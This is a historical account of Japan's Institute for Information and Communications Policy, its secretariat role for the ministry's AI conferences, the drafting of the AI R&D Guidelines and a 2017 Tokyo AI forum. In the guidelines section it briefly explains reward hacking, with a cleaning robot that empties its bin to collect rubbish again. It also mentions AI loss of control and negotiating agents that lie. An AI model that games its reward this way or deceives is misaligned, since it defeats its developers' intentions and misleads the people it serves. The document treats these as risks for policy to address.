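# Japan's Institute for Information and Communications Policy and its international AI forums

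## The institute, its staff and its research

The Institute for Information and Communications Policy (IICP) is the research and training institute of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). Most of its work concerns telecommunications, broadcasting and radio. From 2016, it also ran the expert conferences in which the ministry formed its first positions on artificial intelligence (AI). MIC held international symposia alongside the conferences, beginning in Tokyo in March 2017. Some of the same people worked at the institute, sat on the expert groups and spoke at the symposia, so readers easily confuse the three. The institute is a government office, the conferences were panels of outside experts served by that office, and the symposia were public events formally hosted by the ministry.

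The government created MIC in January 2001 by merging the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications and the Management and Coordination Agency, which is why the ministry's responsibilities are unusually broad. globalEDGE's *Japan*, a short online guide, lists information, communications and postal services among the sectors the ministry regulates, along with elections and disaster prevention. The ministry came to AI through its telecommunications work, so its officials asked more about what would happen once intelligent machines went online than about how to build them.

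### Training school and research office

In a brochure about its work, MIC (2023) gives the institute two duties, basic research on information and communications policy and training for the officials who administer that policy. MIC lists the institute among the ministry's own facilities, alongside the college for local government officials and the institute that trains government statisticians, so it is not an independent think tank. Its research is meant to help the ministry make policy and follows the ministry's agenda. The brochure's example is a study of the metaverse and other virtual spaces.

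The National Diet Library's catalogue record *総務省情報通信政策研究所* (2004) dates the institute to 2003, two years after a merger created the ministry. The record lists no predecessor.

The institute's training takes place in Kokubunji, a city in the west of Tokyo prefecture. Its research department is in Kasumigaseki, the government district in central Tokyo. IICP's *学術雑誌のご紹介* (2019), a flyer for the institute's journal, gives the department's address as the eleventh floor of Central Government Building No. 2, which also houses the ministry's headquarters. The researchers who worked on AI were therefore in the same building as the policy bureaus.

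The training side was substantial in headcount and floor space. MIC (2007) described it for a government committee that was considering whether to let private firms bid to run state facilities. The Kokubunji site then had 18 full-time staff: a head, two department heads, four people in general affairs, five in academic affairs and six instructors. It trained 549 people in fiscal 2006 (Japanese fiscal years begin in April). The longest course lasted twelve months and took junior staff from the ministry's regional bureaus. Most of the others lasted about a week, on subjects such as network security, radio measurement, digital broadcasting and consumer complaints. The main building had 5,790 square metres of floor space and the dormitory another 1,916. Trainees filled only 22.6 per cent of the available bed-nights, and the two main classrooms were in use for only 25 and 42 per cent of the available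 hours. Outside contractors maintained the site for 41.4 million yen a year. The ministry argued against opening it to bids, saying that a residential school has to look after its trainees' health and discipline and that the radio equipment needs specialists. These figures are almost twenty years old and leave out the research department's budget.

The training has changed less than the technology. New recruits still spend about a month on an induction course, split between headquarters and Kokubunji, according to MIC's staff training page, *研修制度*. Officials change posts every two or three years, and about twenty specialist courses prepare them for the next one. IICP's procurement plan, *公表方針等について* (2024), includes contracts for practical training in measuring 5G systems, driving radio-monitoring vehicles and planning television channels. IICP's *見積書提出依頼書* (2025) again invited quotations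 for the driving course, with the head of the institute as contracting officer. This training has little to do with AI, which the smaller operation in Kasumigaseki handled.

### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

The idea around which the institute organised its AI work was "AI networking" (*AI nettowāku-ka*). Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo who chaired the ministry's expert conference, gave the definition in the slides for his opening address at the March 2017 forum, *開会の辞* (2017). It has two parts:

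1. the building of AI networks;
2. the advancement of AI networks, for example when several AI systems work together over the internet.

An "AI network" is any system that includes an AI system connected to the internet or another information and communications network. A group of machines communicating with each other is one example, but a single connected AI system is enough. Earlier ministry documents called this an "AI network system".

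Sudo then distinguished four stages of progress. One of the benefits he expected was household help, so the stages can be illustrated with an elderly man who lives alone and owns a domestic robot.

At the first stage of AI networking, an AI system uses the internet but does not cooperate with other AI systems. A cleaning robot, for example, consults an online service to understand its owner's request and plan the cleaning. A robot that relied entirely on its on-board software, with no internet connection, would fall outside the definition.

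At the second stage, AI systems form networks and coordinate with each other. The robot detects that the rice is running out and arranges a delivery with the supermarket's system. When the delivery clashes with a medical appointment, the robot reschedules the appointment with the clinic's system.

In the third stage, AI networks that include sensors and actuators (devices that turn a signal into movement) link up with a person's body or brain and extend what the person can do. For example, a sensor on a man's leg detects that he is about to stand, and a motorised brace helps him up. With the brace, he can also climb stairs that he could not manage before.

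At the fourth stage, people and AI networks coexist and work together seamlessly in every part of social life. The man now gets help outside his home as well. The bus, the clinic and the shop all adjust to his needs, and he never has to explain them to each system separately.

The stages need not occur in order. Together, a sensor and a brace need only one AI system, so a household could reach the third stage without passing through the second. The list is best read as a scale of how deeply AI enters daily life. It has no dates, though Sudo's slides include a separate assessment of benefits by sector from the 2020s to the 2040s.

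Sudo justified defining the subject by connection rather than intelligence on the grounds that the benefits and risks of a connected AI system can spread at once, including across borders, and grow as systems link up and more people use them. Those of an unconnected system stay, at first, where the machine is. For example, a software fault in an unconnected household robot affects one household, while the same fault in a shared online service affects every household that uses it on the same day, in whatever country. The argument also suited a ministry responsible for networks, since it made AI a question of communications policy. Its weakness is that some of the harms Sudo listed, such as an accident caused by a self-driving car, can happen without a network.

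Legal scholars also used the vocabulary. The project summary *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, on competition in AI networks, repeats the definition in simplified form, along with the ministry's lists of benefits and aims. The project led to a book on law and policy in the age of AI networks.

The 2016 conference coined the name Wisdom Network Society, or WINS, for the society that the process of AI networking should lead to. Junichi Hamada, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo, gave the English wording of the definition in *AIネットワーク化と智連社会* (2017). He described a human-centred society in which people live in symbiosis with AI networks and form "wisdom networks" by creating, distributing and linking data, information and knowledge freely and safely. People, things and events can then cooperate across the boundaries between separate spaces (Sudo's examples are national borders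 and the line between cyberspace and the physical world), which is expected to lead to creative and dynamic development.

The Japanese name, *chiren-shakai*, plays on two characters that are both read *chi*: 知 (knowledge) and 智 (wisdom). One of Sudo's slides carries the motto "from 知 to 智". Hamada defined wisdom as the human ability to use intelligence, on the basis of data, information and knowledge, to design a fitting condition for people and societies and to solve their problems. By this definition an AI system cannot be wise. It can supply the data, information and knowledge, but people still decide what kind of life or society to aim for.

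WINS therefore differs from the fourth stage. A country could have AI throughout daily life and still fall short of WINS if its citizens could not exchange information freely or safely. The definition includes no test of whether a society has achieved WINS. Sudo acknowledged this gap in his list of twenty tasks for the future, which included devising indicators for the effects of AI networking and for prosperity and happiness. The ministry was still paying for work on such indicators in 2019.

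### Officials, researchers and fellows

Career ministry officials run the institute, holding its senior posts for a few years before moving on, as officials do throughout MIC. In March 2017 Masaki Fukuda headed the department responsible for policy research. By 2020 Yutaka Ogawa held the post. MIC's *令和2年度行政事業レビューシート* (2020), an official spending review, lists Ogawa as the person in charge of the AI research programme.

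Researchers with academic backgrounds work alongside the officials. Satoshi Narihara, a scholar of information law, was a senior researcher at the institute in 2017. The institute also has fellows, who contribute expertise without joining the ministry's ordinary career track. Tatsuya Kurosaka was a consulting fellow, and Kenji Takechi was still a special research fellow in July 2026.

Fukuda and Narihara, both panellists at the March 2017 forum, have since moved to universities. Fukuda is a professor at Osaka University, in a centre that studies the ethical, legal and social side of new technology, and also teaches in the university's graduate school of law. Narihara is an associate professor of law at Kyushu University. Both now advise the ministry from outside. MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026) lists Fukuda as a member of the Conference toward AI Network Society, the standing expert group that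 MIC set up in October 2016, and Narihara as a member of the study group for AI governance that works under it. Both men once worked in the office that served such groups, so they know the history of the ministry's guidelines at first hand. They are also less likely than a stranger to question the assumptions behind those guidelines, although the member lists cannot show whether they have done so.

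### The journal and the law study group

In November 2017 the institute founded a scholarly journal, *Jōhō Tsūshin Seisaku Kenkyū* ("Research on Information and Communications Policy"). According to IICP's flyer, the journal publishes invited articles by experts, peer-reviewed submissions, and commentaries on communications statutes by the officials who drafted them. Only a ministry's own journal could easily obtain such commentaries. The first issue of the second volume had a special section on AI networking and the transformation of economic, social and legal systems. A year later, the first issue of the third volume covered privacy and the protection of personal information in the age of AI and connected devices.

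IICP's rules for contributors, *学術雑誌『情報通信政策研究』投稿要領*, limit the journal to work on policy for the electronic circulation of information or the use of radio waves, and exclude anything that is mainly science or engineering. An article on liability for a neural network's errors would therefore qualify, but not one on how to train the network. The first-named author must have worked as a researcher or teacher at a university or a public research body, or have a recommendation from someone who has. An editorial committee reviews manuscripts without the authors' names and holds full papers to the standard of a learned society's journal. The journal also accepts research notes, which present data or questions that might lead to further research. Authors may write in Japanese or English, and the institute keeps the copyright.

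In January 2017, ten months before the first issue, the institute started a study group on information and communications law. According to IICP's *情報通信法学研究会 開催要綱*, its terms of reference, the group meets under the head of the institute, and the research department handles its paperwork. Hamada is the chair. At each meeting, one or more speakers present their research and the members discuss it, normally in public. The group does not try to reach conclusions, and members speak for themselves and not for the ministry, so it produces no recommendations that could be traced into a law or a guideline. It does let officials hear about new legal arguments early and get to know the people who make them.

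The terms of reference list seven subjects, among them telecommunications, broadcasting, the secrecy of communications and personal data, and an eighth heading for anything else the chair accepts. AI is not listed, but in practice it has become the group's main common interest, as the membership figures in MIC's *令和８年度 情報通信法学研究会 分科会構成* (2026) show. In July 2026 the group had 53 members, including the chair and an adviser. Of these, 29 belonged to the subcommittee on communications law, 32 to the one on media law and 49 to the one on AI, which Susumu Hirano of Chuo University chairs. Members may join more than one subcommittee, and so many have joined the AI one that belonging to it does not mean a member specialises in AI. The members come from constitutional, administrative, competition, civil, commercial and criminal law, and seven, including Sudo and several computer scientists, are from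 outside law.

Fukuda, Narihara and Takechi are all members, but only Takechi is listed as affiliated with the institute. Sixteen of the 53 members also appear in the March 2026 lists of the ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society or its governance group, including the chairs of both. The group makes no formal decisions, but it brings together many of the people who advise on the ministry's guidelines in a less formal setting.

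### Commissioned research

The institute also commissions research. From fiscal 2019 it had a budget line for studies of "the progress of AI networking", which also paid for symposia and support to the expert conference. According to MIC's 2020 review, the institute spent 28 million of the 51 million yen budgeted for the first year; it underspent mainly because the pandemic forced the cancellation of a symposium. In the second year it spent 35 million of 41 million yen, according to MIC's *令和3年度行政事業レビューシート* (2021). The ministry said it wanted to take part early in debates at the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so that they would not focus only on the risks of AI or lead to rules unfavourable to Japan.

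The two reviews give the contractors and prices, and for some studies a hint of the method.

| Fiscal year | Contractor | Subject | Cost (million yen) | Method, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | InfoCom Research | Policies for an "inclusive AI economy and society" | 9.8 | Questionnaire survey |
| 2019 | Japan Research Institute | Prospects for the use of AI, and how to apply the guidelines for AI users | 8.3 | |
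| 2020 | Simplex | Use of AI in response to Covid-19 | 4.7 | Interviews and purchased materials |
| 2020 | Japan Research Institute | Prospects for AI in personal life | 3.3 | |
| 2020 | InfoCom Research | The "inclusive AI economy and society", continued | 2.3 | |

KDDI Research, a telecommunications company's research arm, also did a study in 2020 on the use of data abroad and the difficulties of Japanese firms. The largest of these contracts was worth about 90,000 US dollars at the time, enough for a survey and a report but not for a long programme of original research. In 2019 some contracts drew only one bidder, and the ministry explained that other firms it had approached lacked the staff.

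The public record contains little about the studies' results. Neither review gives a finding from any of them. The 2020 review says only that Japan used the studies in domestic discussions to prepare for its part in OECD meetings. These documents show what the institute paid for a survey on the inclusive AI economy, but not how respondents answered.

The ministry proposed to measure the programme's success by counting the international bodies that drew on its research in their discussions. An outside expert, whose comments appear in the 2021 review, objected that this number could not show whether the programme had done any good, and that it might give the impression that the ministry simply wanted more bodies to hold discussions. The expert suggested asking instead whether the programme had given Japanese government participants at international meetings the kind of information they hoped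 for, and whether it could help move the debate in a desirable direction. The ministry agreed to reconsider. The replacement measure in the same document is the number of times Japan took part in international meetings or gave presentations at them, which is easier to count but still measures activity rather than effect.

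## The institute as secretariat of the ministry's AI conferences

Japanese ministries often develop policy with groups of outside experts, such as professors, company executives, lawyers and consumer representatives. These groups have no staff of their own, so a secretariat (*jimukyoku*), usually an office of the ministry, prepares the agenda and discussion papers and drafts the report. Its officials attend the meetings but are not members of the group.

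The institute served as secretariat for two successive groups. The first was the Conference on Networking among AIs ("the 2016 conference"), which ran from February to June 2016. That October the ministry reorganised it into the Conference toward AI Network Society ("the Conference"), which still exists, though the institute is no longer its secretariat.

### Who convened the Conference and who wrote its papers

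Under the terms of reference of October 2016, the Conference was formally a meeting held by the head of the institute, who chose the chair, the vice-chair and the advisers. The chair called and ran the sessions, and could set up subcommittees and choose their members. The institute's research department did the administrative work.

Sudo chaired the Conference from the start. Most of its 31 members were academics, but it also included the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and the Japanese arms of IBM and Microsoft. Two subcommittees did the detailed work. Hirano led the one on principles for AI development, and Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at the University of Tokyo's law faculty, led the one on the impact and risks of AI networking.

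MIC revised the terms in October 2017 and again in October 2018. Both times the head of the institute remained the convener, Sudo the chair and the research department the office, but the Conference's work changed. It began with guidelines for AI developers, turned in 2017 to AI users, and in 2018 added proposals on economic policy. In 2017 a subcommittee on "preparing the environment" for AI, again under Hirano, replaced the one on development principles. The 2018 terms also allowed committees with working groups beneath them. Hirano took charge of the AI Governance Committee, which started that November and was to complete the guidelines for users. Kazumasa Iwata, president of the Japan Center for Economic Research, chaired the Committee on AI Economy, which had a special-interest group on data.

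The institute therefore chose the people who presided and wrote the papers they discussed. The secretariat's issues paper of 13 December 2016 shows how much this mattered. It set out eleven headings for the future guidelines and phrased its proposals as questions, in the form "how would it be to define X as Y?" Under one proposal, anyone who combines several AI systems so that they work as one would count as a "developer", as would any provider that runs an online service on AI it has developed itself. A provider that runs its service on another company's AI would be a "user". This settled which companies the principles would address before the members had agreed on what to require of them. Members were free to reject the definition, but they would have had to argue against a text that was already written.

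This influence had limits. Sessions were open to the public unless the chair decided otherwise, the ministry put the papers on its website, and several members ran companies that had no need to please a research institute. The secretariat had the most control over definitions, headings and timing, and less where a member was willing to object in public, as one did in July 2017.

### From eight items to nine principles

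The best example of the process is the list of principles for AI developers, which began as eight items in the 2016 conference's interim report that April. In the middle of that month, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the government would take them to the G7 information and communications ministers' meeting, which Japan was hosting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April.

There Sanae Takaichi, the minister in charge of MIC, distributed the eight items on a single page, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The page called for an international guideline for "AI to be networked", modeled on the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. Takaichi proposed a discussion at the OECD and elsewhere, and the other countries agreed, according to slides that Tsuchiya (2018) prepared for a United Nations forum on the information society. The ministers did not adopt the eight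 principles.

The Conference then turned the list into a document with a commentary on each principle. The secretariat's January 2017 timetable listed a public consultation, a symposium in March and the next G7 meetings alongside the drafting. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced that the Conference had published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions on 28 July 2017. The list now had nine principles. The table compares the Takamatsu handout with the summary of the draft that Ogura (2023), an MIC official, gave in a talk on generative AI. The numbers show each principle's place in the list.

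| Principle | April 2016 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | (absent) | 1. Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with each other |
| Transparency | 1. Ensure that the system's behaviour can be explained and verified | 2. Pay attention to whether inputs and outputs can be verified and judgments explained |
| User assistance | 2. Take care that the system helps users and gives them choices | 8. Unchanged in substance |
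| Controllability | 3. Ensure that humans can control the system | 3. Pay attention to controllability |
| Security | 4. Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | 5. Pay attention to security |
| Safety | 5. Take care not to endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | 4. The same, with property added, for harm done through actuators and the like |
| Privacy | 6. Take care not to infringe the privacy of users and third parties | 6. Unchanged in substance |
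| Ethics | 7. Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | 7. Unchanged in substance |
| Accountability | 8. Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | 9. Try to be accountable to them |

The new principle, collaboration, was placed first. It already had its own heading, under a provisional name, in the secretariat's paper of December 2016, and it is the principle closest to the ministry's interest in networks. The demands also became milder. Under the handout, developers were to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, while under the draft they were to pay attention to them. Some of the smaller differences may come from translation, since the handout is in English and Ogura's summary is in Japanese, but this softening occurs in three principles.

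The commentary covered technical risk in more detail than the short list suggests. During the consultation, one respondent wanted rules that AI must remain a tool, must not carry weapons and must not copy itself. These rules were not added, but the replies cited related passages already in the draft. Under ethics, developers were asked to bear international human rights and humanitarian law in mind. The passage on controllability covered reward hacking, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the developer's intention. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each piece of rubbish it collects might empty its own bin onto the floor and start again.

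### The developers' objections

Some developers thought the draft covered too much. The main dispute was over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do many kinds of intellectual task instead of one. The draft's definition was aimed mainly at the specialised systems then in use, but it "could include" general ones that changed their own output or programs by learning. Respondents objected that general AI was a distant prospect and that including it might restrict research freedom. Others asked for an exemption for researchers, or pointed out that a university laboratory could not easily build an environment cut off from every network.

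The replies made very few concessions. They rejected an exemption for researchers because research and development now overlap. Work inside a secure sandbox (a closed test environment) already fell outside the guidelines, and a laboratory that connected its system to a network only had to keep the principles in mind. Experimenters who explained a trial to the participants and obtained their consent could give them less help or information than the principles otherwise suggested.

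The two subcommittees met jointly on 20 July 2017, eight days before publication, and the secretariat presented the replies and the revised report. According to the minutes, Yamamoto, a special adviser at IBM Japan who was standing in for a member, rejected the wording "could include". Yamamoto argued that a non-binding text would still restrict research in practice once companies felt they had to comply with it, and that nobody could yet describe the risks of a technology that did not exist.

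Takehiro Oya, a law professor at Keio University, argued that if general AI was so far off, including it could not hinder developers' current work. Oya thought it was also likely to behave less predictably than specialised AI, so it was prudent to include it and remove it once it had proved safe. Itakura, a lawyer, said that without guidelines, in-house lawyers and university ethics committees would have no basis for judging such projects and might be stricter. Itakura also foresaw companies calling ordinary products "general AI" to escape the principles. Kondo, who represented a group concerned with technology for older people, thought the principles were common sense and that developers who opposed them would make users uneasy.

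Others looked for a compromise. Google's representative suggested leaving general AI to a part of the text about future work, and one member proposed explaining neutrally why the definition was so broad. Yamamoto called the second idea an improvement but still would not agree to it. The guidelines' definition, as Ogura quoted it in 2023, covers any software that changes its output or program by learning, with no exception for general AI.

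Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, left the Conference, and it is sometimes said to have done so over the guidelines. In October 2016 its chief executive, Toru Nishikawa, was a member of the Conference, and its chief strategy officer, Hiroshi Maruyama, sat on both subcommittees. A year later neither they nor the company appeared on any of the lists, which don't include reasons for departures. In May 2018 the company commented on a separate set of AI principles that the Cabinet Office was preparing (Preferred Networks, 2018). It argued that a debate about "AI" must specify which systems it concerns, because the answers differ greatly, and it treated general AI as a separate case whose feasibility was not yet in sight. This was close to IBM Japan's complaint, so it is plausible that the company left in protest, but this remains unproven.

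MIC replied to all such objections that the principles did not regulate anyone. It made the same argument in its 2018 replies on the draft principles for AI users, adding that legislating so early could discourage both development and use. One respondent had argued that unpredictable soft law deters investors and that a well-designed statute would be better.

### Influence on the OECD AI Principles

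OECD countries adopted a recommendation on AI, known as the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019. MIC counts it among the results of its own work and, in its 2026 white paper on information and communications, claims "active input" into the OECD's discussions. Iida (2024), in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, traced a path from the Takamatsu meeting through later G7 meetings to the OECD principles and those of the G20. Iida was a senior MIC official and chaired the OECD's committee on digital policy, and so was well informed but hardly neutral. Japan's delegation to the OECD wrote in *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019) that Japan had supported the organisation's studies of AI since 2016.

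People from the OECD confirm part of this account. Sheehan told Japan Spotlight that the organisation's work on AI began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", which allowed it to start on the recommendation. Sheehan may have been polite about Japan because the magazine is Japanese. Wyckoff (2023), a former OECD director, had less reason to be when addressing a conference in Vienna, and headed one slide "How it began: 2016 G7 in Takamatsu". The two organisations also worked together later, for instance on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2017. Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018) reported that MIC's vice-minister for policy coordination, Masahiko Tominaga, called there for international discussion of risks such as opaque systems and loss of control.

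Evidence that Japan shaped the wording is much weaker. The OECD paper *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* credits an expert group with the work behind the draft recommendation. The OECD's five principles overlap with Japan's nine on transparency, security, safety and accountability, but so do many lists that companies, professional bodies and campaigners published between 2016 and 2018. One OECD principle also has fairness in its title, while the Japanese draft of 2017 had no separate principle of fairness.

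Academic assessments support this view. A policy group at the University of Tokyo (2023) wrote that the Takamatsu proposal "catalyzed international attention" to AI governance, a claim about attention rather than content. Ichikawa's history of Japanese AI policy (2025) places MIC's April 2016 principles in the initial period of the country's AI governance, but also finds that Japan's national AI strategies had stressed ethics and governance less than those of other countries. Japan can fairly claim to have put the subject on the OECD's agenda early, but no one has yet shown that it wrote any particular part of the result.

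### When the institute gave up the secretariat

After the OECD vote, the Conference finished its AI Utilization Guidelines, which contain ten principles for users and appeared in August 2019. It then spent three years asking companies how they applied such principles. MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2020) describes the first round of hearings, which covered developers, business users, consumer services, security and insurance. MIC's July 2022 release on the 2022 report still named the institute as the body holding the Conference.

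By March 2026 the institute was no longer the secretariat. The secretariat's slides for the 12 March meeting list the AI Policy Promotion Office, part of the ministry's Global Strategy Bureau, with the consultancy PwC as contractor.

The secretariat work probably moved out of the institute in the first half of 2023. The Conference "restarted" that June, in Ogura's words, after the Japanese government had set up a new AI Strategy Council and the G7 had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, its talks on generative AI. Six of the seven MIC officials at the July 2017 meeting came from the institute. The minutes of 28 June 2023 name fourteen officials, including two vice-ministers and two bureau heads, but none from the institute, although the list ends with "and others". The head of the institute was one of many officials at the next meeting, in October 2023. Ogura, who presented the ministry's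 guidelines to an industry audience in September 2023 and again a year later, worked in the Information and Communications Bureau, so the work may have passed through that bureau before it reached the Global Strategy Bureau.

The rules that MIC published with the Governance Committee's April 2024 membership list still assigned the office work to the institute's research department, apparently because nobody had updated the 2018 text. The contact details on MIC's English press releases do not help date the change either, since they listed the ministry's international bureau as early as 2017.

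### The Conference and the AI Guidelines for Business

The revived Conference had a more practical task. MIC had the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for developers, written for discussion abroad, and a second set for users. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had a third, on how companies should manage AI. As joint secretariat, the two ministries merged all three into a handbook for companies, the AI Guidelines for Business. They published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024, after a month of public consultation, according to their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

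The Conference no longer does most of the drafting. In fiscal 2025 MIC separated it from the Governance Committee, with which it had been meeting. The committee now discusses the changes, and the Conference, as the parent body, approves them. The two still met together on 12 March 2026 to deal with publishing version 1.2, which the ministries had scheduled for the end of that month. The agenda for the update included AI agents, robots and other "physical AI", and consistency with Japan's 2025 AI Act. PwC was the contractor on METI's side as well.

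The secretariat also reported on a survey of companies in five industry associations, carried out in October and November 2025. Some 81 per cent of respondents knew of the guidelines, and 46 per cent had used them in their work, a larger share than a year earlier. Most of the associations specialise in information technology or AI, so the figures are probably higher than for Japanese business as a whole. Some respondents and committee members found the guidelines too long and too abstract. One compared them to a dictionary, because they list what to do but not how to do it. Another complained that companies were not required to follow the guidelines and gained nothing by doing so. In 2017, by contrast, IBM Japan had feared that a voluntary text would bind companies in practice.

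MIC and METI have since set up a joint working group to revise the ten pages on AI risks in the annex to version 1.2.

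## The Tokyo forum of March 2017

On 13 and 14 March 2017 MIC held the AI Network Society Forum, an international symposium at the University of Tokyo. The ministry wanted people from government, business, universities and civil society in Japan, the United States and Europe to discuss the social, economic, ethical and legal questions raised by AI networking, including the planned guidelines for AI developers. It hoped the discussion would help later talks at the G7 and the OECD. The forum came ten and a half months after Takaichi handed out the eight items at Takamatsu, and four and a half months before the Conference published its Draft AI R&D Guidelines.

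The forum took place in Ito Hall, on the university's Hongo campus, with simultaneous interpretation between Japanese and English. MIC's programme lists the ministry as the only host. Three public research bodies sponsored it: the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and RIKEN's AI centre. The Cabinet Office and the newspaper company Nikkei supported the forum, and Kadokawa ASCII Research Laboratories cooperated. IICP had no formal role, but it ran the Conference whose work the forum presented, and two of its staff, Fukuda and Narihara, were on the panels.

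By March the eight items had become nine. Sudo's opening slides showed both lists and sorted the nine by purpose. Collaboration was meant to increase the benefits of AI networks, and the next six, from transparency to ethics, to limit the risks. User assistance supplemented those seven, and accountability concerned what developers owed to other people regarding the other eight. A public consultation on the main issues had closed at the end of January, so the foreign guests were commenting on a text that was well advanced. One version of the plan gave Hirano's talk the title of a draft guideline, "ver. 1.0", but the final programme has the more modest "Toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline".

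### Who came

MIC's programmes, issued in advance, list only the people who were due to speak. Its record of the event, dated 20 April 2017, is better evidence of who took part because it attributes at least one sentence to each of thirteen foreign speakers. Two of them were not in the hall. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was to speak by remote link, and Douglas Frantz, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, by video.

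Won-ki Min's attendance is unconfirmed. Min, a South Korean deputy minister who chaired the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, was scheduled to speak for ten minutes on how the international community was preparing for AI networks. MIC recorded no remark by Min and did not list South Korea among the countries represented. However, Sudo said that people from "Asian countries" had taken part, and the record is so short that it could easily have omitted a ten-minute talk.

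The programme also changed in smaller ways. An earlier plan included a keynote by a director from the European Parliament's secretariat and government participants from Malaysia. Robert Bray, head of the secretariat of the Parliament's legal affairs committee, spoke instead, and the later list did not include Malaysia. On the second day Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University summed up the round table that Hitoshi Mitomo, the Conference's vice-chair, had been due to moderate.

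MIC said the participants included government officials from the United States, the EU, Italy, Germany and France, but this overstated how well those governments were represented. The main American speaker on policy had already left the government, the only German on the programme was a university professor, and the French panellist was a technology expert from the country's atomic energy commission who advised the economy ministry.

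### Governments, companies and Jaan Tallinn

The American was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy chief technology officer at the White House. His keynote shared its title, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with the White House's October 2016 report on AI. Felten said that decisions made with AI must be fair, accountable and free of bias, but that the technology was too young for new regulation of research and development. He said governments should instead interpret and apply existing laws and develop soft law, meaning standards that are not legally binding. On this view, a bank that let an AI system turn down loan applicants would still have to obey existing discrimination law, and the software would not need a special statute.

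The OECD had two speakers. Frantz argued that countries should start discussing AI's benefits and risks at once, however the technology might develop, and said that the OECD wanted to take the discussion further. Anne Carblanc, who headed its digital economy policy division, wanted flexible guidelines that did not depend on any particular technology, built on high-level principles such as transparency, privacy, accountability, safety and non-discrimination. She also wanted risks managed throughout an AI system's life, not just before release, because the system may later process new data and serve new kinds of users.

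Bray said that international cooperation should rest on soft law rather than hard law. This is a little surprising, since the Parliament's legal affairs committee had recommended civil law rules on robotics only a month earlier. Bray may have been distinguishing cooperation among countries, where a treaty would be slow, from legislation inside the EU. Bray was firmer in saying that AI must not harm human beings, that this came before everything else, and that it called for international standards.

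Benedetta Arese Lucini gave a five-minute message from the government of Italy, which chaired the G7 in 2017. The English programme that Nikkei (2017) put online lists her as an adviser to the minister of economic development, while the Japanese documents list her as an adviser to the minister of economy and finance. She warned against regulating so heavily that innovation suffered. She also wanted governments to talk regularly with consumer organisations and representatives of citizens, who had few places on the forum's programme.

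The two company speakers on the first day were trustees of the Partnership on AI, an association that large technology companies had founded in 2016 to study good practice. Horvitz, its interim co-chair, called for open dialogue and research. He wanted researchers to analyse scenarios in which AI becomes unsafe, share the problems and remedies they found, and look for bias, errors and opacity in machine learning. Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and technical adviser to the Conference's subcommittee on development principles, was scheduled to interview Horvitz over the link for ten minutes afterwards.

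Greg Corrado, a principal scientist at Google and co-founder of its Google Brain research group, focused on developers' obligations to users. He said developers should state clearly what a system is meant to achieve, how people should and should not use it, and what happens to their data. But he thought it unrealistic to apply one method to every kind of AI system. Neither company speaker is on record as opposing the guidelines. Companies in the Conference itself raised sharper objections that July.

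Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, represented a different concern. He had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both study dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He had appeared in Tokyo before. Research Organization of Information and Systems' *Tokyo Roundtable on Existential Risks and AI* (2016) billed him as the guest of Japanese scholars, policy makers and business leaders at a closed two-hour meeting in January of that year. His talk at the public forum had a broader title, "Social and Ethical Implications brought by the Advancement of AI". According to MIC's one-sentence summary, he argued that people must take risks such as the loss of control over AI seriously, and that experts from many fields, together with citizens, should discuss principles for research and development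 internationally.

Two former university presidents gave the main Japanese lectures. Hamada (2017), in *AI Networking & Wisdom Network Society*, described how the law once assumed strong, rational individuals who decide for themselves and take responsibility. It later had to recognise that people are often weak, judge badly and need help, and that they may become independent only with support from a community or the state. Hamada said AI could widen the gap between those who can use it and those who cannot keep up, and wanted communities to help close it. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University said that AI systems serving different masters will have conflicting aims, so countries need to agree on how such systems can negotiate and cooperate without breaking human moral rules. For instance, two shopping agents bidding for the last hotel room should not be free to lie to each other or to the hotel.

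### The panel on governance

The first day ended with an 85-minute panel on how to govern AI networking, moderated by Sudo. The panellists listed in the programme were Felten, Carblanc, Bray, Arese Lucini, Corrado, Tallinn, Hori, the law professor George Shishido, and Yasuhiko Taniwaki, who headed MIC's Global ICT Strategy Bureau.

Shishido's slides contain the fullest argument from the panel. Physical space, on this account, has nation states with central powers to regulate. The internet is decentralised, and its rules come mostly from industry, sometimes together with public bodies, with international coordination only on particular problems. AI networks fit neither model, for the reason Sudo had given, and need a framework of their own. Shishido offered six methods as examples:

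- guidelines for the research and development of AI;
- guidelines for its use;
- international sharing of best practice;
- recommended models from standards bodies and similar groups;
- voluntary disclosure by developers to users;
- reduced liability for users who keep to the developer's terms or take out "AI insurance".

The last item would give people a practical reason to comply. For example, a hospital that used a diagnostic system exactly as its developer specified might owe less, or nothing, if the system made a mistake.

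Shishido mainly proposed that governments start discussing principles for users at the same time as principles for developers. An AI system keeps learning from network data after the developer delivers it, and it may change in ways the developer did not foresee. Guidelines for developers alone would not cover problems that arose at that stage. The Conference turned to users later in 2017. However, the idea probably came from the Conference rather than from the debate on stage, since Shishido was vice-chair of its subcommittee on development principles and Sudo's opening slides had already divided governance into development and use.

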